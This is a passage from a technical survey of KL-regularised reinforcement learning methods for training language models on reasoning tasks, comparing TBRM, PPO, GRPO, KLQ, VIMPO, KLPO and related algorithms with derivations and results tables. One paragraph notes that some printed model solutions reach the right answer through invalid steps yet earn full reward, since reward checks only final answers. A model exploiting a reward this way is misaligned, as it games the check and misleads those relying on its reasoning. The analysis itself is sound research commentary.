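| **7 billion, before training** | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| PPO, one sample | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| TBRM, one sample | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| GRPO, four samples | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| TBRM, four samples | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

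These scores were not among the best even in 2025, when R1-Zero scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024. The experiment compares algorithms on small models with short answers.

With equal numbers of samples, TBRM scored higher in 16 of the 24 comparisons, tied in four and lost four. Its average lead was between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Every method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by at least 16 points, and increasing the samples from one to four raised TBRM's average by another 2.5 points, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than either training or the number of samples. Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM as consistently better than PPO and GRPO in the preprint, but in the published version they say that it "matches or surpasses" them, which fits the table better.

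The individual differences could also be due to chance. On AIME24, the larger model scored 1.6 points more with TBRM than with GRPO and 1.3 points less than with PPO. With 32 sampled answers to each of 30 problems, such a difference has a standard error of up to about 2 points from sampling alone, not counting variation between training runs. The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than any single score, although the six scores in each row of the table come from the same trained model.

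The settings weren't quite equal either. TBRM's learning rate was 2 to 2.5 times PPO's policy learning rate, and one of the four TBRM runs used a different rate from the others. For PPO and GRPO, Yuan and colleagues stayed close to the settings recommended for their training software. The difference in learning rates isn't unfair in itself, because a rate that suits one loss may not suit another, but tuning PPO and GRPO in the same way as TBRM might have closed a gap of one point. PPO and GRPO both used a KL penalty weight of 0.001, half of TBRM's $\beta$, so their targets were slightly different from TBRM's, but this probably made little difference at such low weights.

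TBRM's savings in computing are clearer. With one sample per problem, it used 33% less GPU memory than PPO and 22.5% less time per step on the larger model. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four samples, though its average score was about one point lower. When both used four samples, TBRM and GRPO needed similar resources. Much of the saving therefore comes from having no value network and generating fewer solutions. Plain REINFORCE with a running-average baseline has both of these advantages too, so it would have been a useful fourth method in the comparison.

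Yuan and colleagues also print four solutions to illustrate the trained model's reasoning habits, such as checking and backtracking. Two of them reach the right answer by invalid steps. In a problem about a hyperbola, the model derives $1/b^2 = -1$ and concludes that $b^2 = 1$. In a counting problem, it sets up an equation with an extra term and then ignores that term. Both solutions would earn the full reward in training, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

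### Short answers and fresh samples

The limit of 2,048 tokens makes it hard to predict how TBRM would do on long chains of reasoning. The log-ratio in the loss is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. If training has raised the log-probability of a correct solution by an average of 0.05 per token, then at $\beta = 0.002$ this contributes about 0.2 to the error at 2,048 tokens and about 1.6 at 16,384. The contribution at 16,384 tokens exceeds the reward, so the update would make the correct solution less probable. A value of $\beta$ that suits short answers may therefore be much too high for long ones.

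Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM as fully off-policy, but their experiments didn't test that. At every step, the current model generated a new batch of solutions and was updated once on them. This is essentially on-policy training, where TBRM's update is close to a policy gradient. So only the theorem supports the claim that TBRM can learn from any source, and the theorem's coverage condition is hardest to meet for long texts. A direct test would train on samples that are many updates old, as Huang and colleagues did with VCPO.

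The closest evidence, from the offline ShiQ experiments, is mixed. Using one squared error per response did not hurt the results, but leaving out the reference value, as TBRM does, made them worse.

### Later extensions

The Countdown experiments from the previous section used TBRM's loss on a model with half a billion parameters, with and without comparing errors within a group of responses. They also tried relabelling failed attempts. If the target is 24 and the model's arithmetic gives 30, relabelling changes the target in the prompt to 30, and the attempt becomes a correct one. The comparison also included RLOO:

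| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 51% | 74% |
| TBRM | 55% | 74% |
| TBRM with group errors, 100 steps | 56% | 78% |
| TBRM with group errors, 150 steps | 46% | 84% |
| TBRM with group errors and relabelling, 200 steps | 64% | 74% |

The ranking depends on when training stops. With group errors, another 50 steps lowered pass@1 by ten points and raised pass@16 by six. With relabelling, the model tended to collapse after 200 steps, possibly because it had overfitted to the invented targets.

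Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a related method a much larger test in *Bellman Policy Optimization*. They also add up the errors over a response before squaring the total, but they penalise moving away from the model that generated the samples rather than from a fixed reference policy. The prompt's value is then the ordinary expected reward, which they estimate by averaging the rewards of 16 responses. They prove that this squared loss has the same optimal policy as solving the penalised problem separately at every prefix.

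Song and colleagues train with a loss that they derive from this one through a series of approximations, and it looks much more like GRPO. The most important approximation fixes each response's error at its value before the update, which is the reward minus the group average. The error then no longer shrinks as the policy approaches its target, so nothing in the loss stops training at the target, and they bring back clipping.

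All that remains of the derivation is a new weight that replaces the importance ratio. If a token's probability was $\mu$ when the model generated it and is $\pi$ now, the weight is $(1.1 - \mu)/(1.1 - \pi)$. When a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its importance ratio is 2, but this weight is only about 1.01. With an upper clipping limit of 1.2, the probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.19 before clipping stopped it, compared with 0.012 in GRPO.

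Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Their method's average accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 peaked at 50.5%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 47.4% for the best of the three other policy gradient methods. They picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, which inflates all the peak scores, but their method also led at the end of training, with 49.4% against 45.5% for the runner-up. This is good evidence for the new weight at a realistic response length, but not for TBRM, because they didn't test it and their final loss no longer contains a squared error.

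## KLQ and PPO: when value learning and policy gradients coincide

On fresh samples, TBRM's update is close to a policy gradient, and Song and colleagues derived a method much like GRPO from a squared error. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) gave a general reason for this in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They proved that under certain conditions policy gradients and soft Q-learning make the same update on average.

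### One error, two gradients

Start by treating the whole response as a single action. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for $Q$ gives

$$Q(x,y) = V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Any set of Q-values has this form for some policy and some value, so a network that outputs $\pi$ and $V$ also represents $Q$. Soft Q-learning fits $Q$ to the observed reward by minimising $\frac{1}{2}(Q - R)^2$.

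Write $R_\beta$ for the penalised reward, $R - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its average over the policy's own responses is the usual KL-penalised objective $J$. The error $Q - R$ equals $V - R_\beta$, so the gradient for one response is

$$\left(V - R_\beta\right)\left(\beta \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) + \nabla V(x)\right)$$

Now average over responses from the current policy. The product of $V$ and $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias to REINFORCE. The average of $R_\beta \nabla \log \pi$ is the gradient of $J$. This leaves

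$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \tfrac{1}{2}(Q-R)^2\right] = -\beta \nabla J + (V - J)\nabla V$$

Descending the first term raises $J$, as a policy gradient does. Descending the second moves $V$ towards $J$, as PPO does with a separate loss for its value function.

In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, suppose training starts from the reference policy with $V = 0$. Only "bb" has a nonzero error, and its gradient for the first-step logit of b is −1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. On average, one in a hundred samples is "bb", so the average gradient is −0.0045. This is $-\beta$ times the true policy gradient of 0.009.

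The token-level proof repeats this calculation at every prefix. The value of the prefix replaces $V(x)$, and the reward minus the KL penalties of all later tokens replaces $R$. No gradient passes through this target. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument based on convex duality, which is rigorous for single actions and heuristic for sequences.

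### When the equality fails

The samples have to come from the current policy. If another model wrote them, the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is generally not zero, so the baseline $V$ changes the average gradient. A value that is too high then lowers the probability of every text in the data, good or bad, and one that is too low raises it. Strictly, the equality holds for only one update, because the samples are slightly out of date after that.

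The policy gradient must also include future KL penalties. Many implementations penalise only the divergence at the current token and leave out that token's effect on later divergence. Their gradient differs from that of soft Q-learning, whose Q-values include later penalties. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions of the policy gradient on Atari games, and the version with future penalties did as well or slightly better, even with settings tuned for the other. Without any penalty, $\beta$ is zero and the formula for $Q$ gives every response the same value, so the squared error doesn't depend on the policy.

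An entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty, but the two aren't quite equivalent, because the bonus equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy. When an ordinary Q-learning program for Atari switched to soft values, the entropy version did slightly better than the original and the KL version did worse, perhaps because the constant adds reward at every step and so favours longer games. In text, it would favour longer outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the constant is $9.2\beta$ per token.

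The relative weight of the two terms is the condition that matters most in practice. The squared error multiplies the policy gradient by $\beta$ but not the value term, so the value term has a relative weight of $1/\beta$. In the Atari experiments $\beta$ was 0.01, giving a weight of 100, while policy gradient methods normally use about 0.5. The larger weight made both methods unstable, so Schulman and colleagues rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning gradient to the usual proportions. The two methods' learning curves, averaged over three random seeds, were then almost identical in most games.

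That is good evidence that the equality survives sampling noise, but a plain squared error would not have behaved like a well-tuned policy gradient.

### How KLQ works

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, turned the formula for $Q$ into a training method for language models, KLQ. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, with an extra output that estimates the value of each prefix. Each round of training has three steps:

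1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. For each token, the program computes $Q(s_t,y_t) = V(s_t) + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the error $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,y_t)$. The target is $Q(s_t,y_t) + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$
3. Training makes several passes over the batch, minimising the squared difference between $Q$ and its fixed target.

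KLQ has no separate loss for the policy, no importance ratios and no clipping. The policy changes because it is part of $Q$.

KLQ is nonetheless very close to PPO. Substituting the formula for $Q$ into $\delta_t$ gives $r_t - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the same term that appears in PPO's advantage estimate when the reward includes the KL penalty. Given the same responses and values, KLQ's first update therefore changes the policy in the same direction as PPO's for every sample, not just on average. The two methods still differ in that the PPO program Brown and colleagues used rescales its advantages, and KLQ has no equivalent step. KLQ's value term also has a relative weight of 20 at their default $\beta$ of 0.05.

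The experiments used four updates per batch. From the second update onwards, KLQ and PPO differ in what stops a token's probability from rising. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, the policy still equals the reference policy, and the value stays fixed. A token with an advantage of 0.009 reaches its KLQ target when it is $e^{0.009/0.05} \approx 1.2$ times as probable, and one with an advantage of 0.09 when it is about 6 times as probable. PPO's usual clipping removes the incentive to raise either token's probability beyond 1.2 times its starting value. For an advantage of 1, the KLQ factor would be $e^{20}$, which is impossible unless the token's initial probability is at most $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. The value therefore has to change to absorb most of the error. In practice, the small learning rate and the limit of four updates do much to restrain the probabilities.

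### The sense in which KLQ is a form of PPO

Brown and colleagues prove a different equivalence, which covers complete solutions instead of single gradient steps. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the way that each round moves the targets from the old Q-values towards the new estimates. If every round solves its regression exactly, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}), \qquad \beta' = \beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

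where the first term averages the estimated advantages over the new policy's tokens, at prefixes that the old policy reached. This resembles a variant of PPO that penalises moving away from the previous policy instead of clipping. The standard variant measures that divergence in the other direction, from the old policy to the new one.

Schulman and colleagues had similarly found that moving the Q-values a small fraction of the way to their targets, with the values of prefixes held fixed, amounts to a natural policy gradient step. Natural policy gradient methods measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

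The theorem does not fully describe the experiments, however. Brown and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout, which makes $\beta'$ zero and removes the penalty that makes the method resemble PPO. The proof also assumes data that cover every prefix and token, and a network flexible enough to fit them. The experiments update a real network four times on each batch, which neither this theorem nor the one from 2017 describes.

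### KLQ and PPO on summaries and dialogue

The experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful and harmless replies in a conversation. They used Pythia models with one billion parameters, already fine-tuned on each task. Each run trained on 75,000 responses with settings the software's developers had chosen for PPO.

| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Final penalised reward | Similar | Similar, with KLQ slightly behind at times during training |
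| Training time, KLQ | 5 h 16 min | 4 h 34 min |
| Training time, PPO | 5 h 16 min | 4 h 32 min |
| Preference of GPT-4o mini | KLQ at every $\beta$ tested | KLQ at every $\beta$ tested |

Varying $\beta$ produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence for KLQ and PPO, and Brown and colleagues attributed most of the differences to noise. KLQ seemed somewhat less sensitive to the learning rate. Its best $\lambda$ was around 0.95, whereas *Back to Basics* found that 1 was best for PPO.

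The judge's preference is the more surprising result but also the less certain. For each task and each $\beta$, GPT-4o mini compared responses to only 32 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. If the 64 verdicts were independent, an 80% confidence interval around an even split would extend about 8 points either way. Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the true figure could be nearer 11 points, and a 95% interval would be about 1.5 times as wide. KLQ's lead at every setting is some evidence that the preference is real, since each setting involved new training runs, but the 32 prompts stayed the same. The comparison also did not adjust for length.

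Brown and colleagues suggest that models trained with KLQ may write better text because KLQ handles the KL penalty in a more principled way. Both methods apply the penalty identically in the first update on each batch, so it can't explain a difference there. It could matter in the three later updates, because KLQ recomputes the log-ratio as the policy changes while PPO keeps the penalty it calculated at the start. I would treat the two methods as tied until someone repeats the comparison with more prompts and several runs per setting.

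### A preference-trained model as a Q-function

DPO trains on pairs of responses without sampling new ones or estimating values, but *From r to Q* derives the DPO loss from the same soft Bellman equations. Path consistency implies that $\beta$ times the optimal policy's log-ratio for a token equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. Summed over a whole response, this gives the reward minus $V^*(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V^*(x)$, so it cancels from the difference between their sums, leaving the usual DPO loss.

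The derivation lets us interpret each token's log-ratio as the credit that token receives. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the first b of "bb" receives 0.216 under the optimal policy and the second receives 0.753, although the whole reward arrives with the second. The first b earns credit because it leads to a more valuable prefix. The paper reports that DPO models learn some credit assignment of this kind, and that beam search improves their outputs.

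The paper also proves that each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and concludes that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it applies equally to an untrained model, whose implied reward would be meaningless. DPO adds a way to fit the implied reward to people's choices. Its loss depends only on each response's total implied reward, so the division of credit among tokens has to come from other comparisons that share a prefix, or from how the network generalises.

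### VIMPO: values without a value network

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and PPO needs a value function to do better. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get separate advantages for tokens from the log-ratios alone. They subtract from each token's log-ratio its average over all possible next tokens, which is the KL divergence at that prefix:

$$A_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$$

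At the policy they aim for, this is the token's true advantage, and the advantages in a response add up to its reward minus the expected reward for the prompt. VIMPO trains towards that condition with a squared error, using the average reward $\bar{R}$ of eight responses as the expected reward:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_t A_t - (R - \bar{R})\right)^2$$

No gradient passes through the KL term. A proof by Song and colleagues for a similar loss shows why one total per response can determine every token's advantage. Both $A_t$ and the true advantage average to zero over the next token. If their totals agree for every possible response, their running sums must also agree at every prefix, so their values at each token must agree too.

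VIMPO uses ordinary expected rewards as values and leaves out future KL costs, so it doesn't meet one of the conditions of the 2017 theorem. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, its target policy generates "bb" 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the optimal policy under the usual objective. At the $\beta$ of 0.0005 that Kang and colleagues used, the difference hardly matters because both policies generate "bb" practically always.

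The small $\beta$ also makes the gradient nearly the same as that of REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline. For a correct solution with a reward 0.5 above the group average, the log-ratios, minus their averages, would have to add up to 1,000 before the error disappeared, and the two gradients nearly match when the sum is far below that.

VIMPO then adds a second loss, PPO's clipped objective with $A_t$ as the advantage. This loss doesn't use the reward directly. It reinforces tokens whose probability training has already raised, relative to the reference policy, by more than the average for that prefix. Without this loss, the model still improved but learned more slowly.

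Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 54,000 mathematics problems. In the noisy runs, which lasted 200 steps, they flipped a quarter of the correctness labels:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
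| GRPO, noisy rewards | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy rewards | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO led on every benchmark, but each row comes from a single training run. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients while keeping the shared settings the same for both methods. They didn't compare VIMPO with PPO, the obvious baseline for token-level advantages. Computing the exact KL divergence requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which could take a lot of compute for large models and long responses.

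### TBRM as a policy gradient with a group baseline

The 2017 theorem requires fresh samples. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, found a connection that holds whoever wrote the responses. Yuan and Xie had also worked on TBRM, whose loss is the squared difference between the prompt's value and the penalised reward, $(V - R_\beta)^2$. For responses from any policy $\mu$, its average for one prompt splits into two parts:

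$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(V - R_\beta)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}_\mu(R_\beta) + \left(V - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R_\beta]\right)^2$$

If the network can shift the arbitrary level of the logits freely for each prompt, it can reduce the second part to zero, and the best policy is the one that minimises the variance. The gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}_\mu(R_\beta) = -2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(R_\beta - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R_\beta]\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

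Gradient descent on this loss is, up to the factor $2\beta$, a policy gradient update that subtracts a group average and uses no importance ratios. GRPO uses a related but more complex update.

The two methods have the same best policy but may approach it differently during training. TBRM uses the model's current estimate of $V$ as its baseline, while the group method uses an average over several responses. TBRM can therefore learn from one response per prompt, but its baseline is worse until $V$ is accurate. The version of TBRM that compared errors within a group on Countdown puzzles was essentially the group method. The proof, like path consistency, relies on deterministic transitions.

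### Differences in practice

These results leave several choices that affect a real training run:

| Method | Source of the baseline or value | Responses per prompt | What restrains repeated updates on one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned value function | One | Clipping |
| KLQ | Learned value function | One | The error shrinks near the target |
| TBRM | The model's logits | One | The error shrinks near the target |
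| VIMPO | Group average and log-ratios | Several | A shrinking error in one loss, clipping in the other |
| Group-baseline policy gradient | Group average of penalised rewards | Several | The KL cost inside the penalised reward |

KLQ saves nothing over PPO in computing, since it needs the same models and the same samples.

The source of the data makes a larger difference. Suppose that in the two-token example the policy equals the reference policy, but the training data contain all four outputs equally often. The group-baseline update for the first-step logit of b is then 0.125, about 14 times the true policy gradient of 0.009, because "bb" makes up a quarter of the data instead of a hundredth. Importance weights would multiply the contribution of "bb" by 0.04 and bring the average update back to 0.009, but this would remove most of the benefit of having good examples. The unweighted update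 is still zero at the optimal policy, where all four outputs have the same penalised reward of 0.031, even though it is not the gradient of $J$.

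## KLPO and other regressions on samples from older models

The group-baseline update needs no importance ratios, but its KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference policy. In asynchronous training, the distance between the current policy and the older model that generated the samples causes problems. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) penalizes distance from that older model instead. The resulting method, KLPO, turns learning from old samples into a least-squares problem, and several earlier methods solve versions of the same problem.

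### A target relative to the sampler

Write $q$ for the sampler, the model that generated a response. Its probabilities are the ones that the generation software actually used, so they include any numerical mismatch with the training software. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, q)$$

This is the usual objective with $q$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the optimal policy is $q$ reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives an equation that holds for every response:

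$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - c(x), \qquad c(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the sampler's responses. Each response's gradient is its error times the gradient of its log-probability. The exact policy gradient for old samples contains the same error, but multiplies it by the importance ratio $\pi/q$. The two gradients agree on average when the policy equals the sampler, and both are zero at the optimum, but elsewhere they generally differ.

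The ratio still enters the error, but only through its logarithm. For the earlier 1,000-token response with a ratio of 21,000, the logarithm is about 10. This changes the error by 0.1 when $\beta = 0.01$, which is small next to a reward of 1, but by 5 when $\beta = 0.5$. The regression therefore avoids the exponential growth of the ratios, but the errors for long responses can still depend more on length than on reward.

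The penalty also no longer keeps the policy close to the pretrained model, because it only limits how far each step moves from the current sampler. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the first target raises "bb" from 1% to 6.9%. If each trained model then becomes the next sampler, the next two targets are 36% and 80%.

In an asynchronous system, one batch can contain responses from several samplers. Zhang proves that with the same reward and $\beta$, two different samplers never have the same target, so a model trained on responses from both ends up with a compromise between the two targets.

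### Comparing two answers

As in DPO and contrastive policy gradient, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the unknown constant $c(x)$, provided that both came from the same sampler:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{q(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

With rewards of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and $\beta = 0.5$, their log-ratios should differ by 2. If the sampler gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.04, training should multiply the odds between them by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, making the correct answer about 1.8 times as probable as the wrong one. If the log-ratios so far are 0.3 and −0.1, they differ by only 0.4, so training keeps increasing the difference.

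REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) is this regression. It fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. Contrastive policy gradient uses the same loss with a fixed reference policy in place of the sampler. For larger groups, Zhang shows that comparing every pair is equivalent to computing $R - \beta \log(\pi/q)$ for each response and subtracting the group's average. The average depends on the current policy, so the program has to recompute it at every update.

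Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in January 2025, used a simpler substitute. Its objective fits each response's $\beta \log(\pi/q)$ to its reward minus the group's average reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) class the Kimi models' training as "SPPO-like" in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. SPPO, a method from 2024, fits each response's log-ratio to the share of comparisons it wins, minus one half.

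The sampler's average reward is never higher than the correct constant $c(x)$, because Zhang's formula says that $c(x)$ equals this average plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the sampler to the optimal policy. If the sampler solves a problem half the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the average reward is 0.5 and the constant is 0.72.

### One answer per prompt

Comparisons require at least two responses to the same prompt from the same sampler, which takes a lot of compute when each response is a long session with tools. With only one response, the group average is the response's own value, so the error is always zero. KLPO avoids this problem by applying the regression to tokens instead of responses.

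At each prefix, the sampler's advantage for the next token replaces the reward. These advantages average to zero over tokens drawn from the sampler, so the best-fitting constant at prefix $s$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid s))$, which depends on the two models' probabilities but not on any reward.

The advantages are still unknown, but Zhang proves that the final reward can replace them without changing the average gradient. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the token's probabilities under $\pi$ and $q$, the update follows

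$$\left(R - \beta \log \rho_t\right)\left(\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\nabla \log \pi(v \mid s_t)\right]\right)$$

The second bracket subtracts the average gradient over all the tokens that the sampler could have chosen. Suppose the sampler picks b with probability 0.1 and the current policy picks it with probability 0.2. Without the subtraction, the gradient for b's logit is 0.8 when the sampled token is b and −0.2 when it is a. This gradient averages −0.1 over old samples, so even a constant reward would move b's probability back towards its old value. With the subtraction, the two values become 0.9 and −0.1, which average to zero. An arbitrary constant in the reward then has no effect on average, and the method needs no baseline, value network or group.

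Marek and Ryabinin had proposed this centring in September 2026, with only the reward in the first bracket. KLPO's extra term, $-\beta \log \rho_t$, makes the update a regression because it shrinks the update as the policy approaches its target.

KLPO also has a version with one error per response, which fits $\beta$ times the sum of the response's token log-ratios and KL divergences to the reward. This is the exact loss of Song and colleagues without the prompt's value. Zhang shows that the value has no effect on the average gradient.

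Both versions have a slightly different target policy from the one the whole-response formula gives. They score an initial b as if the sampler, rather than the improved policy, would continue the response. In the two-token example, their first target gives "bb" a probability of 5.4% instead of 6.9%.

In return, KLPO's token-level versions can handle tools with random results. Suppose the model has only one possible action, and a fair coin flip then sets the reward to 1 or 0. Every policy earns 0.5 on average. With $\beta = 0.5$, the whole-response formula gives the prompt a value of 0.72, because its target would make the coin land on the winning side more often, which no policy can do. In the token-level versions, the coin only adds noise.

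The subtraction requires the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position. Zhang's alternative is to draw a few extra tokens from that distribution, which keeps the average gradient correct and needs no further text or rewards. Storing only the most probable tokens, or only the token in the response, introduces bias. The version that needs the fewest resources multiplies each token's gradient by $(1-q)/(1-\pi)$, a weight that Song and colleagues use in a smoothed form.

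Zhang reports no experiments and leaves large-scale tests to later work, so it isn't yet clear whether KLPO trains better models than existing methods. Importance ratios, an alternative to KLPO, work better in practice than their theoretical problems suggest. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes asynchronous training that keeps a ratio for each token and also uses one response per prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with a published 36.3% for GRPO, which trained synchronously on twice as many responses.

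*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests what happens when a program simply ignores the age of its samples. A model with about a billion parameters trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and split each batch of samples into 32 successive updates. Each method had two runs:

| Treatment of old samples | Accuracy in the two runs |
|---|---|
| On-policy reference | 52.6% |
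| Clipped token ratios | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| Clipped whole-response ratios | 52.3%, 53.1% |
| No correction | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| Unclipped token ratios | 48.0%, 46.3% |

An ordinary policy gradient therefore did worse with the ratio removed than with the ratio clipped. If a regression does better, it must be because of its log-ratio term, which this experiment didn't include. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) instead restrains updates using only the likelihood of the samples under the current policy.

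### Soft Policy Optimization

A year and a half before KLPO, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, had tested a related regression on text from many sources. They kept a fixed reference policy and trained the model so that

$$V_0(x) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \approx R(x,y)$$

The left side starts at the prompt's soft value and adds a credit for each token. The running total after each token acts as that token's Q-value. These totals satisfy path consistency for any policy, so only the last total needs training. TBRM uses the same equation but takes the prompt's value from the logits. Cohen and colleagues instead estimated it once, from 800 reference-policy samples per problem.

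They gave correct programs a reward of 0 and incorrect ones −1, and set $\beta$ to about 0.087. If the reference policy solves a problem in 10% of attempts, $V_0$ is about −0.2. The log-ratios of a correct solution should then add up to $0.2/0.087 \approx 2.3$, which makes the solution ten times as probable as under the reference policy.

Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming contests and compared the method with PPO at the same $\beta$. One run used only newly generated programs. In another, half the data were stored correct solutions from people, a larger model, the reference policy and earlier training runs.

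Pass@10 rose steadily with Soft Policy Optimization, and rose further with the stored solutions, but fell slightly with PPO. PPO reached a higher pass@1, 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for Soft Policy Optimization with stored solutions and 6.0% without them. Soft Policy Optimization also trained 85% faster, mainly because it sent new weights to the sampling machines after every ten batches instead of after every batch.

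The experiment provides the off-policy evidence that was missing for TBRM, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the regression, because all the stored solutions were correct and the comparison didn't include supervised fine-tuning on them. The main runs also used a cross-entropy loss for the regression, although the model learned faster with a squared error in shorter tests.

The methods differ in what they fit and in how they deal with the unknown constant:

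| Method | What training adjusts | What it should match | Treatment of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | The difference between two responses' values of $\beta \log(\pi/q)$ | The difference between their rewards | It cancels |
| Kimi k1.5 | $\beta \log(\pi/q)$ for one response | The reward minus the constant | The group's average reward |
| Soft Policy Optimization | $V_0 + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | The reward | 800 samples before training |
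| KLPO, one error per response | $\beta$ times the summed log-ratios and KL divergences | The reward | The KL divergence at each token |

### Which updates leave the best policy unchanged

The choice of constant matters more with old samples than with fresh ones. Cao and colleagues study updates in which each old response contributes the product of a weight for the whole response, its reward minus a baseline for the prompt, and the gradient of its log-probability. The reward may include a KL penalty. They ask when such an update is zero at the optimal policy, so that training would stay there once it arrived.

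They prove that this is possible in only two ways. Either the weight is proportional to the importance ratio of the whole response, or the reward includes the KL penalty and the baseline equals the optimal soft value when the policy is optimal.

The KL penalty works because it gives every response the same penalised reward at the optimum (0.031 in the two-token example), so subtracting that value leaves zero for every response. Without the penalty, good and bad responses have different rewards at the optimum, and their contributions to the update cancel only if the importance weights make the old samples representative of the optimal policy.

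Suppose instead that the reference policy generated the samples and the baseline is their average reward, 0.01. At the optimum, every output then gets an advantage of 0.021, and training pulls the policy back towards the sampler. REBEL's comparisons are sound by this standard because the average they subtract includes the penalty, but Kimi k1.5's average reward and GSPO's length-normalised ratio are not.

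A method that fails the test can still be useful. The conditions concern a single point, which a real training run may never get near, and they don't measure how quickly or reliably an update approaches it. GSPO's kind of ratio did as well as on-policy training in the GSM8K experiment. The KL condition also relies on deterministic transitions, so passing the test may not be enough when a tool returns random results.

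### A more cautious target

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that successful methods work because they aim at a more cautious target than the exponential one, $q\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$. They dispute the usual account of ratio-free training, which is that old samples are enough because the equation for the exponential target holds for every response.

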